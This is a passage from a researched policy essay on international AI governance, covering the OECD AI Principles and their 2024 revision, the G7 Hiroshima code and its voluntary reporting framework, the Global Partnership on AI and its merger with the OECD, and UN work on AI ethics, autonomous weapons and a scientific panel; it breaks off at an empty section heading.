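A shared definition makes it easier for a company that sells in several countries to find out whether its product counts as AI, and lets regulators compare notes without first arguing over what they are regulating. But a definition does not require anyone to do anything. The duties in the AI Act are the EU's own, and some have no counterpart in the OECD principles. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies building general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category in the Act, must report serious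 incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU has put off its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, the paper also notes, so those obligations will come years after the definition.

The Council of Europe's treaty is called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. A convention binds states, which then have to act through their own laws, whereas the AI Act puts obligations directly on companies. The convention's title resembles the second OECD principle, adopted in 2019, under which AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". That resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than the definition, because the Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation and would have written about these subjects anyway. Its Parliamentary Assembly lists the convention and the OECD Recommendation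 side by side as responses to the same challenges.

### Copied wording and changed conduct

Most of the evidence on how the principles affected national policy comes from the OECD, which has an interest in the answer. Its 2024 review found that 41 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, up from only a few countries in 2017. By January 2024, the OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The OECD took these numbers as a sign of the adherents' commitment to the principles.

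The numbers do not show that the principles caused the policies. Interest in AI was rising everywhere, and many governments would have written a strategy without the OECD's advice. The data also come from the governments themselves, since the OECD asks an official in each country to report new policies twice a year. When OECD staff compared the national strategies with the principles, they found a good deal in common. But the examples they gave, which did not include safety, were inclusive growth, human-centred values, research funding and training. These themes are likely to appear in almost any government's plan for a new technology.

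Explicit borrowing is better evidence, and the review lists several cases. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national strategies draw on the principles. Britain and Israel adopted cross-sector principles that reflect them, and Japan cited them in major government initiatives. NIST's risk guidance uses an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. So the OECD gave governments a common vocabulary, as its supporters had hoped, although most of these documents are voluntary, like the principles themselves.

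The summary of the OECD's review gives no example of the principles changing conduct, such as a ministry withdrawing an unsafe system or a company delaying a product because of them. The review says that arrangements for monitoring and evaluating national AI strategies were "still rare", with Canada as an exception. Few governments could therefore know whether their own strategies had changed anything, let alone whether the OECD was responsible.

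Saeri and his co-authors, most of whom work at the research group MIT FutureTech, provide an indirect test for companies. In early 2026, they gathered 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and looked for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. They found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of these risks, and estimated that the same was true of 62% of the largest 1,000. Nearly half of the sampled companies had their headquarters in the United States, which has supported the principles since 2019.

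The same study found that 85% of the companies developing general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, which means AI systems acting against human intentions or values. The OECD principles mention discrimination but not misalignment, so they may have shaped what companies talk about. The difference could also have a simpler explanation, since discrimination is already illegal in many countries.

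These figures cover only what companies publish. A company may manage a risk carefully without mentioning it in public, or mention one and do nothing. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Even so, under the principles AI actors should be open and manage risks systematically, and seven years after the principles were adopted, many very large companies gave no public sign of doing either.

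### The 2024 update

In May 2024 the OECD Council revised the rest of the Recommendation. The Council added text on misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and called on companies to work with their suppliers and users to manage risks. It also asked governments to make their AI rules work together across borders, because many countries were now writing them.

The most important addition on safety says that if an AI system risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour", people should be able to override it, repair it or shut it down safely. This is closer to the concerns of researchers who study advanced AI than anything in the 2019 text. But the mechanisms need only be in place "as appropriate", and the safety standard is still that a system should not pose "unreasonable" risks. The revised text's examples of risks include harmful bias and threats to privacy,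 labour rights and intellectual property, but not weapons or loss of human control.

The Council also set a timetable for future reviews. The next is due by 2029, within five years of the revision, and later reviews can be up to ten years apart. The principles can be updated sooner, as the quick change to the definition showed, but a ten-year interval suits privacy rules better than it suits AI.

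### The Hiroshima code of conduct

By the time of the 2024 update, the G7 had a separate text for advanced AI. Its leaders started the Hiroshima process in May 2023, and the OECD was involved from an early stage. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists four parts of the resulting package: an OECD report on generative AI, a set of guiding principles, a code of conduct and joint projects. G7 digital ministers adopted the package in December 2023, and the leaders endorsed it.

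*The Gender Code* (2025) counts twelve guiding principles, which cover areas such as finding and reducing risks, reporting incidents, marking AI-generated content and protecting personal data. The code of conduct gives developers more detailed guidance in 11 actions. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review for the Brookings Institution, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain that the G7 designed the guiding principles to build on existing international ones. HAIP stands for "Hiroshima AI Process".

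The code is more specific than the OECD principles in two ways. It is written for organisations that develop advanced AI, whereas the principles address everyone involved in any AI system. Some of the actions it calls for are also easy to check. An outsider can find out whether a company has published a report on its systems, but can hardly judge whether it has met a standard as general as "robust, secure and safe". Like the principles, the code is voluntary.

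In March 2024 the G7, then under Italy's presidency, committed to monitoring how companies applied the code. It gave the job to the OECD, as the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) records. Seventeen organisations helped design a questionnaire, which the OECD tested that summer and launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk evaluation and security to research spending. The OECD publishes each company's answers in full under the company's name, and the company is supposed to update them every year. OECD staff also summarise what the answers have in common.

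As Bogen and her co-authors describe the framework, it defines "advanced AI systems" as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. This is nearly the OECD's definition of any AI system, and it sets no minimum level of capability, so the framework covers many more organisations than the handful that build frontier models. Some participants interviewed for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) welcomed this because the questions could then cover small language models and other new developments. The drawback is that a framework for the most powerful systems collects a lot of information about ordinary ones.

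Supporters of public reporting can point to climate policy. Companies used to disclose their emissions in whatever form they liked, until an international task force recommended a common format in 2017. Comparable reports gave regulators something to standardise, and some regulators later made reporting compulsory. Saeri and colleagues cite research on Britain, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government required them to report. This is evidence that companies changed their conduct under a compulsory scheme, but reporting under the Hiroshima framework is still voluntary.

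### Who has reported

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, since at least 15 reported in both years. Japanese, American and French organisations are the most numerous. The list includes RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in Korea.

The leading developers are less well represented. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine of them on safety, and only three of the nine have reported: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three took part in the first round (OECD, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic filed again in 2026, as did Microsoft, which is not one of the nine.

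| Developer in the *AI Safety Index* | Hiroshima report by the end of November 2026 | Relevant circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Helped to design the questionnaire |
| OpenAI | Yes | Helped to design the questionnaire |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Helped to design the questionnaire |
| Meta | No | Helped to design the questionnaire |
| Mistral AI | No | Helped to design the questionnaire and pledged in May 2026 to report |
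| xAI | No | Based in an eligible country |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai | No | Based in China, outside the eligible countries |

Chinese companies were not eligible to take part. According to Bogen and colleagues, an organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or adhered to the AI Principles. China had endorsed the G20's version of the principles, but that did not qualify. The rule also excluded organisations from 13 of the countries that support the Hiroshima process through its "Friends Group", including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Bogen and colleagues recommended admitting these organisations, but that change would not admit companies from China, which has the largest group of leading developers outside the United States.

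Meta and xAI had no such obstacle. Mistral AI may still report, since it was among the more than 50 organisations that had pledged to do so when the OECD (2026) published their pledges and launched a new version of the questionnaire in May. Fewer than half of them had reported by the end of November. Amazon, which reported in 2025 and pledged to do so again, was also missing from the 2026 list. The OECD's next analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027, so some of the others may be waiting until then.

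The three developers that reported also received the three highest overall grades from the Future of Life Institute. Reporting under the Hiroshima framework is one of the institute's 37 indicators, but it counts for too little of the grade to explain the pattern. More likely, companies that already publish a lot about safety find it easy to fill in another questionnaire. If so, the framework produces little information about the developers that outsiders know least about.

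### What the reports contain

Bogen and her co-authors read the first 24 reports and found them informative but high-level. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third linked heavily to other documents. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Many companies wrote about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but they rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly distinguish what they were already doing from what they planned to do. Part of the problem was that many of the questions asked only whether an organisation did something, not how.

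Some of the companies with the most to report gave surprisingly little detail. Developers of the largest models tended to refer readers to their own safety frameworks and technical documents and were vague about how those policies worked in practice. Anyone who already followed these companies would have learned little from such a report.

OECD staff took a more favourable view in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, noting that organisations building highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The 2019 principles had nothing like this. But each company chooses its own thresholds. Several developers had also promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set them, so the Hiroshima reports may only have recorded a change that came from elsewhere.

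The best evidence that reporting itself changed what companies do comes from Ema and her co-authors, who spoke to staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Many said that preparing the answers had made different departments talk to one another and work out who was responsible for what. This benefit is modest, and the evidence for it comes from the people who wrote the reports.

Version 2.0 of the questionnaire dealt with some of the early complaints. It combines tick-boxes, which make it possible to count answers, with written responses. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use other people's systems. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of 31 organisations reporting between June and September 2026 built or used agents. Twenty of the 26 described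 specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight said they assessed the whole system, including the model, the tools an agent could use and the data it could reach.

The questions still have a large gap. Saeri and colleagues observe that version 2.0 asks about systemic risks and invites companies to describe uses that would be intolerable. But it does not ask a company which risks it faces or which safeguard is meant to address each one. A company could complete the form by describing its risk management in general terms, without naming any of its own risks.

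### Whether anyone checks

The OECD's website says that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content" of the reports before publication and that each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its own report. The OECD gives participants a form of recognition, but this does not certify that they comply with the code of conduct. Saeri and colleagues call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

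Publication lets other people compare the reports with what they know, but companies have resisted being ranked. When Ema and her co-authors showed a sample ranking to a meeting of participants and officials in Tokyo in June 2025, some objected strongly. OECD staff later passed on the argument that rankings could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The argument has some merit, because if nobody verifies the answers, a company that admits a weakness will look worse than one that conceals it.

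That argument supports verifying the reports more than it supports leaving them unranked. Peer pressure works only if people can see who is doing badly, and a voluntary scheme has little else to rely on. Companies with weak practices also have a reason to oppose comparisons. Bogen and her co-authors suggested a middle course in which reports would list which parts an outsider had audited, who did the audit and what they found. They also thought governments could consider the reports when buying AI systems or awarding funds, which would give companies a financial reason to take part. The pressure is currently weak. In their survey of 110 people in the AI field, about half knew of the framework but not in detail.

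Binding law may eventually provide some of the missing discipline for companies that do business in Europe. The French safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions touch on subjects that the EU rules cover, but only 58% of those, or a little under half of the questionnaire, match the EU requirements at least partly. Where the two match, a company can use the same evidence for both. Regulators receive the technical documents that the AI Act requires, and the Hiroshima answers are public, so a European official could notice if a company was telling the public something different.

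## The Global Partnership on AI, from planned expert panel to merger with the OECD

Before either the AI Principles or the Hiroshima questionnaire existed, Canada and France proposed a body to give governments an independent assessment of what AI can do, which neither text provides. In June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Quebec, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group of experts from government, industry and civil society. They wanted it to become the "global reference" on AI, according to Mila's *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*. That December they announced a mandate for the group, by then called the International Panel on AI. They modelled it on the IPCC, according to Simonite's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020).

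From the start, the AI panel only loosely resembled the IPCC, which assesses climate science as a whole every few years. Under the mandate on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, the AI panel would instead write reports when its members asked for them. It would also look for gaps between other international AI projects and help coordinate them, which is a job more for officials than for scientists. The mandate suggested eight themes, including access to data, the future of work and human rights, but none mentioned safety or measuring what AI systems could do.

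### The American refusal

France took over the G7 presidency in 2019 and continued to promote the panel. In May, France and Canada set out a structure with a steering committee, a secretariat and working groups, and said they would launch the panel at the leaders' summit in Biarritz that August. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union as interested. The United States was not on the list, and its opposition stopped the launch.

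At Biarritz the G7 agreed only to "continue to explore ways" of sharing AI research results and bringing international AI initiatives together (G7 Research Group, *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, 2020). Trudeau and Macron had described the panel's purpose in almost the same words, so the G7 accepted much of that purpose without creating the panel.

Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, explained the American position to WIRED in January 2020. She feared the group would be "too heavy-handed" and repeat work the OECD was already doing. The worry about duplication was reasonable, since the OECD had its own network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed. Cédric O, the French digital minister, replied that Western countries needed common rules to avoid ending up with AI being used to control the population, as in China.

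China was also the reason the Americans gave for changing their minds. G7 technology ministers met online on 28 May 2020 and agreed to launch the body as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology". But the United States wanted to limit GPAI's role. Kratsios said his side had worked hard to make clear that it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel*.

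The fullest account of these years is *A new institution for governing AI?* (Brookings Institution, 2024) by Andrew Wyckoff, who directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation from July 2009 to July 2023 (Brookings Institution, *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, 2023). He writes that the United States joined partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. He adds that the Trump administration wanted a different name because "International Panel" recalled the IPCC and climate change.

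Wyckoff places Canada's G7 presidency in 2017 and France's in 2018, each a year too early. *Canada concludes successful G7 presidency* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2018) confirms that Canada's was in 2018, and *Previous G7 Summits* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) dates France's Biarritz summit to August 2019. Wyckoff also attributes the new name to American membership, but Simonite was already using it in January 2020, when the United States was still refusing to join. The founders may have changed the name to persuade the United States to join.

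### How GPAI worked

GPAI's 15 founding members were the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union. Their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, 2020), published on 15 June 2020, based the partnership on the OECD AI Principles and on "shared democratic values".

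The OECD hosted a secretariat in Paris, but experts in four working groups did the substantive work. The groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The experts developed projects, a steering committee recommended which ones to pursue, and a council of member governments approved them. Researchers and administrative help came from two expert centres, CEIMIA in Montreal and Inria, the French national institute for computer science, in Paris. Japan later added a third in Tokyo.

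By 2023 GPAI had about 150 experts, more than half of them scientists. In their 2022 annual report, the experts still used the language of the IPCC to describe their task, which was to assess the scientific, technical and economic information on AI's impacts, along with options for "adaptation and mitigation". Yet GPAI had become more like a small research programme than a scientific panel. None of the 13 projects in that report was a general assessment of AI. One project catalogued AI tools for fighting pandemics, another helped small farms to adopt AI, and a third collected examples of AI in the workplace.

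Wyckoff blames GPAI's disappointing results on its structure, budget and mission, and concludes that the merger with the OECD will fix all three problems. As a former senior OECD official, he had reason to favour the merger, but GPAI's own documents support much of his criticism.

### Control by two founders

According to Wyckoff, Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and accepted the OECD as host mainly for legal and administrative convenience. Their centres oversaw the working groups, so the two countries organised nearly all the substantive work. Other governments and the OECD had no clear way to contribute and came to see GPAI as belonging to Canada and France.

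The Montreal centre had national aims as well as international ones. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) has a chapter on promoting "Quebec and Canadian expertise in responsible AI", alongside chapters on funding and on including poorer countries. A centre that depends on Canadian public money would want to show Canadians what they were getting for it, but it was also supposed to serve every member equally.

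The experts' top priority in 2022 was instead a closer connection with member governments. They wanted governments to join the steering groups of individual projects or help put the results into practice. Joanna Shields, the outgoing chair of the expert group, thought governments needed to trust the experts and listen to them. She thanked the Montreal and Paris centres for their help and did not complain that they had too much control.

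Some other members also took part. Singapore worked with GPAI on technologies that let organisations use sensitive data without exposing it, and the United Kingdom funded a catalogue of data for AI projects on cutting carbon emissions. The structure therefore did not prevent willing governments from contributing, but it may have discouraged less willing ones, since a government that doesn't see a project as its own has little reason to use the results.

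### No dependable budget

Wyckoff estimates that any new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI had no such guarantee. Governments can easily pay an international organisation like the OECD, but he says it is nearly impossible for them to fund a centre that belongs to another government. GPAI had also attracted members by letting them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Uncertain funding led to frequent staff changes and slowed its early work.

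By 2024 each member's contribution towards the secretariat was €54,000, according to GPAI's merger proposal (2024). Even if all 29 members had paid, the total would have been about €1.6 million a year, far below Wyckoff's minimum. The centres had their own funding from their national governments, but that made the projects dependent on the founders. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), Canada and France provided the basic funding for projects, and new proposals for 2024 needed extra money from any member willing to adopt them.

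One of the proposals that needed a sponsor was a plan to audit AI developers' compliance with safety codes of conduct. It appeared in November 2023, just after the G7 published the Hiroshima code, which still has no such audit.

### A mandate with two meanings

Wyckoff thinks GPAI's most basic problem was probably confusion over its mission. Many of the experts believed they would recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European governments insisted that officials would make policy at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI would supply practical tools for carrying it out.

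Statements from the time support what he says. Kratsios had said in 2020 that GPAI would not set standards, but in 2022 Shields wrote that its role was to "uphold global accountability and set the standards" for AI. At GPAI's 2021 summit, Macron had encouraged high expectations by telling the experts that heads of state and government were "counting on" them, and that it would then be up to governments to decide on collective rules. Experts who heard the speech could reasonably have expected governments to act on their advice.

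The experts made 12 recommendations to member governments in 2022, though some were too vague to be much use. One was to "consider the merits of either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", which most governments with an interest in AI were already doing. It is hard to tell whether the experts wrote so cautiously because they lacked a policy mandate or because they could not agree on anything stronger.

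Meanwhile the OECD produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking AI incidents. Wyckoff argues that these practical results drew experts away from GPAI. He is crediting his own former directorate, but it deserves some of that credit, since the definition entered European law and GPAI has had no comparable success.

### What GPAI produced and who used it

GPAI's experts collected 140 examples of AI use at work from more than 15 countries over three years. They wrote ten principles for the fair use of AI in the workplace, guides to data rights, and an introduction to intellectual property for small companies. They also designed a way for social media companies to study whether their recommendation systems push users towards terrorist and extremist content. They promoted this method through the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against such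 content. In 2023 they counted 18 projects as delivered.

Most of the evidence on whether governments used this work comes from GPAI itself. The 2022 report defined "impact" as what a project had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the UN's development goals, so a project could count as having an impact even if no official had read its report.

France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested a website to help small companies adopt AI, which was the clearest case of government use. Singapore's partnership on data and the British funding also show that some governments valued particular projects. All of these projects were pilots or research, and none required a government to change a law or policy.

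Inma Martinez, who succeeded Shields as chair of the expert group, made a stronger claim in the 2023 report. She wrote that some of the experts' proposals had reached the US Congress and the European Commission and become part of "Executive Orders and AI directives". But she did not name the orders or directives, or say which proposals they contained, so the claim is hard to check.

### Advanced AI before and after ChatGPT

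GPAI's experts noticed the rise of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, before most governments did. In their 2022 report, written before ChatGPT came out, the experts warned that such models were opaque and "weakly controllable" and could aid misinformation and fraud. They also observed that companies were doing most of the research because it took so much computing power. But none of that year's 13 projects was about foundation models. The main new project they planned in response was on regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision.

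After the release of ChatGPT, American officials asked GPAI for a quick analysis of generative AI. Martinez called the expert centres and working-group chairs together in January 2023. This led to an online "town hall" for experts and governments on 15 May, five and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Officials asked about copyright, liability, misinformation and gaps in existing rules. The experts recommended giving scientists and developers outside the leading companies more access to computing and other resources.

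Four days later, G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and asked GPAI to support their new process with practical projects. This gave GPAI a chance to handle the technical side of the G7's work on advanced AI. Its experts proposed a project called SAFE (Safety and Assurance of Generative AI), which would draw on all four working groups. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, GPAI's council had not yet approved it.

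Governments' interest had shifted towards generative AI. At a workshop in Montreal that September, 80 people from 18 countries proposed 44 initiatives, many of them on generative AI. The organisers cancelled a session on climate change, one of GPAI's four official priorities, because too few people signed up. The work plan changed more slowly. Of the 25 projects listed for 2024, only five mentioned generative AI or generative models in their titles, and three of those were about jobs.

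One GPAI paper did propose a specific rule for developers of frontier models. *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (2025) argues that a company should have to provide a way to detect a new model's output before releasing the model to the public. The idea may be older than the paper's date on the OECD's website, since Martinez mentioned work on detection in 2023. The rule would help people identify AI-generated text and images, but it would not address how a model could help someone plan an attack.

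### Growth from 15 to 29 members

GPAI did much better at attracting countries. It had 25 members by late 2022 and 29 by 2024, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, which do not belong to the OECD. Wyckoff calls this growth GPAI's "most demonstrable success" and credits Canadian and French diplomacy. It was an achievement when many international bodies were struggling, and it gave some developing countries a place in discussions they would otherwise have missed.

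But membership is a poor guide to how useful GPAI was. Governments that joined had to support values they mostly accepted already, and at first they could contribute as little as they liked. These light requirements made GPAI easy to join, but they also left it short of money and gave its members little stake in the results. China, whose absence had helped to persuade the United States to join, remained outside.

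Cihon and colleagues warned in 2020 that an ineffective central institution might block better efforts. GPAI does not seem to have done so. Britain, a founding member, organised the Bletchley summit while GPAI was still running. Governments also looked outside GPAI for the regular scientific assessment that Canada and France had first proposed. They turned to the report chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and later to the UN's scientific panel.

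### The merger with the OECD

The immediate cause of the merger was the approaching end of an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting GPAI's secretariat, which was due to expire in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a replacement and failed, so they extended the old agreement until 30 June 2024. A small group of governments then proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or join the OECD's work on AI and keep its own name.

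GPAI's executive council chose the OECD in March. It approved the detailed plan on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, after which silence would count as consent. India, which was chairing GPAI, announced the merger at a meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. According to the OECD (2024), the new body brought together 44 countries, including the OECD's 38 members and six others that had belonged to GPAI.

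| | GPAI before the merger | GPAI since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who organises the experts' work | Centres in Montreal and Paris, later also Tokyo | The OECD secretariat, under the members' direction |
| Main source of money | Member contributions for the secretariat; Canada and France for basic project funding | The OECD's core budget, plus €20,000 a year from members that do not already pay into it |
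| Status of published work | Reports give the experts' personal opinions | All members must approve work that carries the GPAI name |
| Role of the expert centres | Support and oversee the working groups | Propose projects and join discussions, without a vote |

These changes address much of what Wyckoff criticised. Canada and France no longer control the work through their centres, the secretariat has steadier funding, and the experts have direct access to the officials who write OECD policy. The centres can still run projects outside the official programme, but they must find their own funding and use a separate "affiliated" brand.

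The merger also has drawbacks. Experts who criticise a member government's policy now need that government's consent to publish under the GPAI name. Members outside the OECD have an equal say within GPAI, but OECD members adopt the overall budget on which GPAI depends. Much of the control that Canada and France gave up has gone to the OECD secretariat, which drafts the documents and runs the meetings.

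Since then the centres have mostly held workshops and developed projects. At the Tokyo centre's 2025 event, officials and experts from Southeast Asia and elsewhere designed projects on "human-centric" AI, according to OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI*. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) announced a similar event on tools for governing AI. The centres are also planning an online collection of tested AI tools, training programmes and examples of good practice, according to OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. This work resembles what GPAI did before the merger and has little to do with the risks of frontier models. The OECD's other AI work now comes under the same partnership, so it is hard to say what GPAI itself adds.

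GPAI has continued to grow and now has more than 500 experts and 46 member countries, as well as the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Its ministerial council met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside that month's AI summit. New members must show that they actively promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and every existing member must agree to admit them. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, joined that February, which suggests that members now care more about wide membership than about the coalition of democracies that Kratsios described in 2020.

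## What the United Nations processes produced

The UN now has the kind of expert panel that Canada and France could not get the G7 to set up, but the panel's members did not take office until 2026. Between 2019 and 2021 the UN had no single programme on AI. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, was taking advice on digital technology in general, UNESCO was drafting a text on ethics, and diplomats in Geneva were discussing weapons that choose their own targets. The new panel grew out of Guterres's digital work. The weapons talks have stayed separate from the UN's other work on AI.

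### The digital cooperation panel and the 2020 roadmap

Guterres's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Kemp and colleagues advised in 2019, published *The Age of Digital Interdependence* that June, a few weeks after the OECD AI Principles. AI was one subject among many, and the first recommendation was about affordable internet access for every adult by 2030. On AI, the panel wanted developers to build autonomous systems whose decisions people could explain and answer for. It recommended audits and certification to check this, and opposed letting machines make life-and-death decisions.

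The panel also outlined three ways to organise international cooperation on digital technology, including a stronger version of the Internet Governance Forum. None was the specialised UN body for AI that Kemp and colleagues had proposed.

Guterres followed this with a *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* in June 2020. He wrote that developing countries were largely absent from the main discussions of AI and that the many existing initiatives lacked coordination. He planned an advisory body on AI with members from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society, but did not appoint one until October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. It may have taken the alarm about generative AI to make him act on the plan.

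### UNESCO's recommendation and readiness assessments

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the widest agreement on AI ethics of those years. The United States, which had the most leading AI developers, was not among them because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 but announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

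The text is longer than the OECD's and in places stricter. It opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behaviour. It also covers subjects the OECD principles barely mention, such as culture and gender. But it is just as voluntary, and nobody will rule on whether governments are breaking it, so they can quite easily accept a clause against mass surveillance. China, whose police use facial recognition on a large scale, adopted the text along with everyone else.

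UNESCO's main tool for putting the recommendation into practice is the readiness assessment. A government that volunteers for one works with UNESCO and local experts to answer a long questionnaire about its laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. UNESCO then publishes a country report that describes the gaps and recommends ways to fill them. The assessment has no pass mark. By UNESCO's count, more than 70 countries had started or finished one by 2025, a wider reach than the Hiroshima questionnaire has among companies.

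Chile is the best-known case of a UNESCO readiness assessment that led to government action. It was the first country to complete one, in 2023, and in May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO deserves only part of the credit, because Chile had had an AI policy since 2021 and legislators were already discussing regulation. For most other countries, the only visible result is the assessment report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's new body of 40 experts, compiled an inventory of corporate, national and international instruments for governing AI and found that evidence of their real-world effectiveness "remains thin". That finding covers far more than UNESCO's work, but nothing suggests that readiness assessments are an exception.

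### The talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further action by a person. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks began informally in 2014, and a formal group of government experts has met since 2017.

In November 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles. The most important are that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. A state that develops a new weapon should find out whether international law prohibits it. States should also consider the risk that terrorists will acquire such weapons or that hackers will interfere with them. The principles do not define or ban autonomous weapons,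 and they do not specify how much control a person must have over an attack.

The group works by consensus, so a single country can stop it from going further, and the United States and Russia have both opposed a new treaty. The General Assembly, which does not require consensus, adopted a nonbinding resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against.

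Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and repeated it to the Security Council in September 2025, according to SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (2025). On 24 November 2026 he was still urging states to begin negotiating, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Seven years after the eleven principles, the experts are still discussing what a treaty might contain. Guterres told the Council that current wars had become testing grounds for AI that helps choose targets.

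### From an advisory body to a General Assembly resolution

The advisory body that Guterres finally appointed in October 2023 had 39 members. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN secretariat, among other things. The members considered an international AI agency of the kind OpenAI's founders had suggested in 2023, but decided not to recommend one for the time being. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the current scientific panel the direct product of the advisory body's work.

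While the advisory body was working, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each took a resolution to the General Assembly. The American resolution, in March 2024, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and urged states not to use systems that could not comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution, in July, was about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and neither government had to give anything up to support the other's resolution.

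In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology attached to a broader UN declaration called the Pact for the Future. It included a decision to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Diplomats began negotiating the details in January 2025. The third draft of their text, published on 24 June, made explicit that it covered only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

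Governments also argued about how independent the scientists should be. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted more say over who joined the panel and a loose link through which governments could guide its administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Everyone agreed to keep technology companies at a distance. Governments also distrusted the UN's agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money, and wanted them to give the panel only practical support.

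The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. Oweke considers it vague and thinks this is because governments could not agree on fuller instructions. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, were more impressed and called it a "timely and substantive step". Both views are reasonable, because the resolution created two institutions when governments were finding it hard to agree on much, but did so partly by leaving out the things they disagreed about.

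### How the scientific panel works

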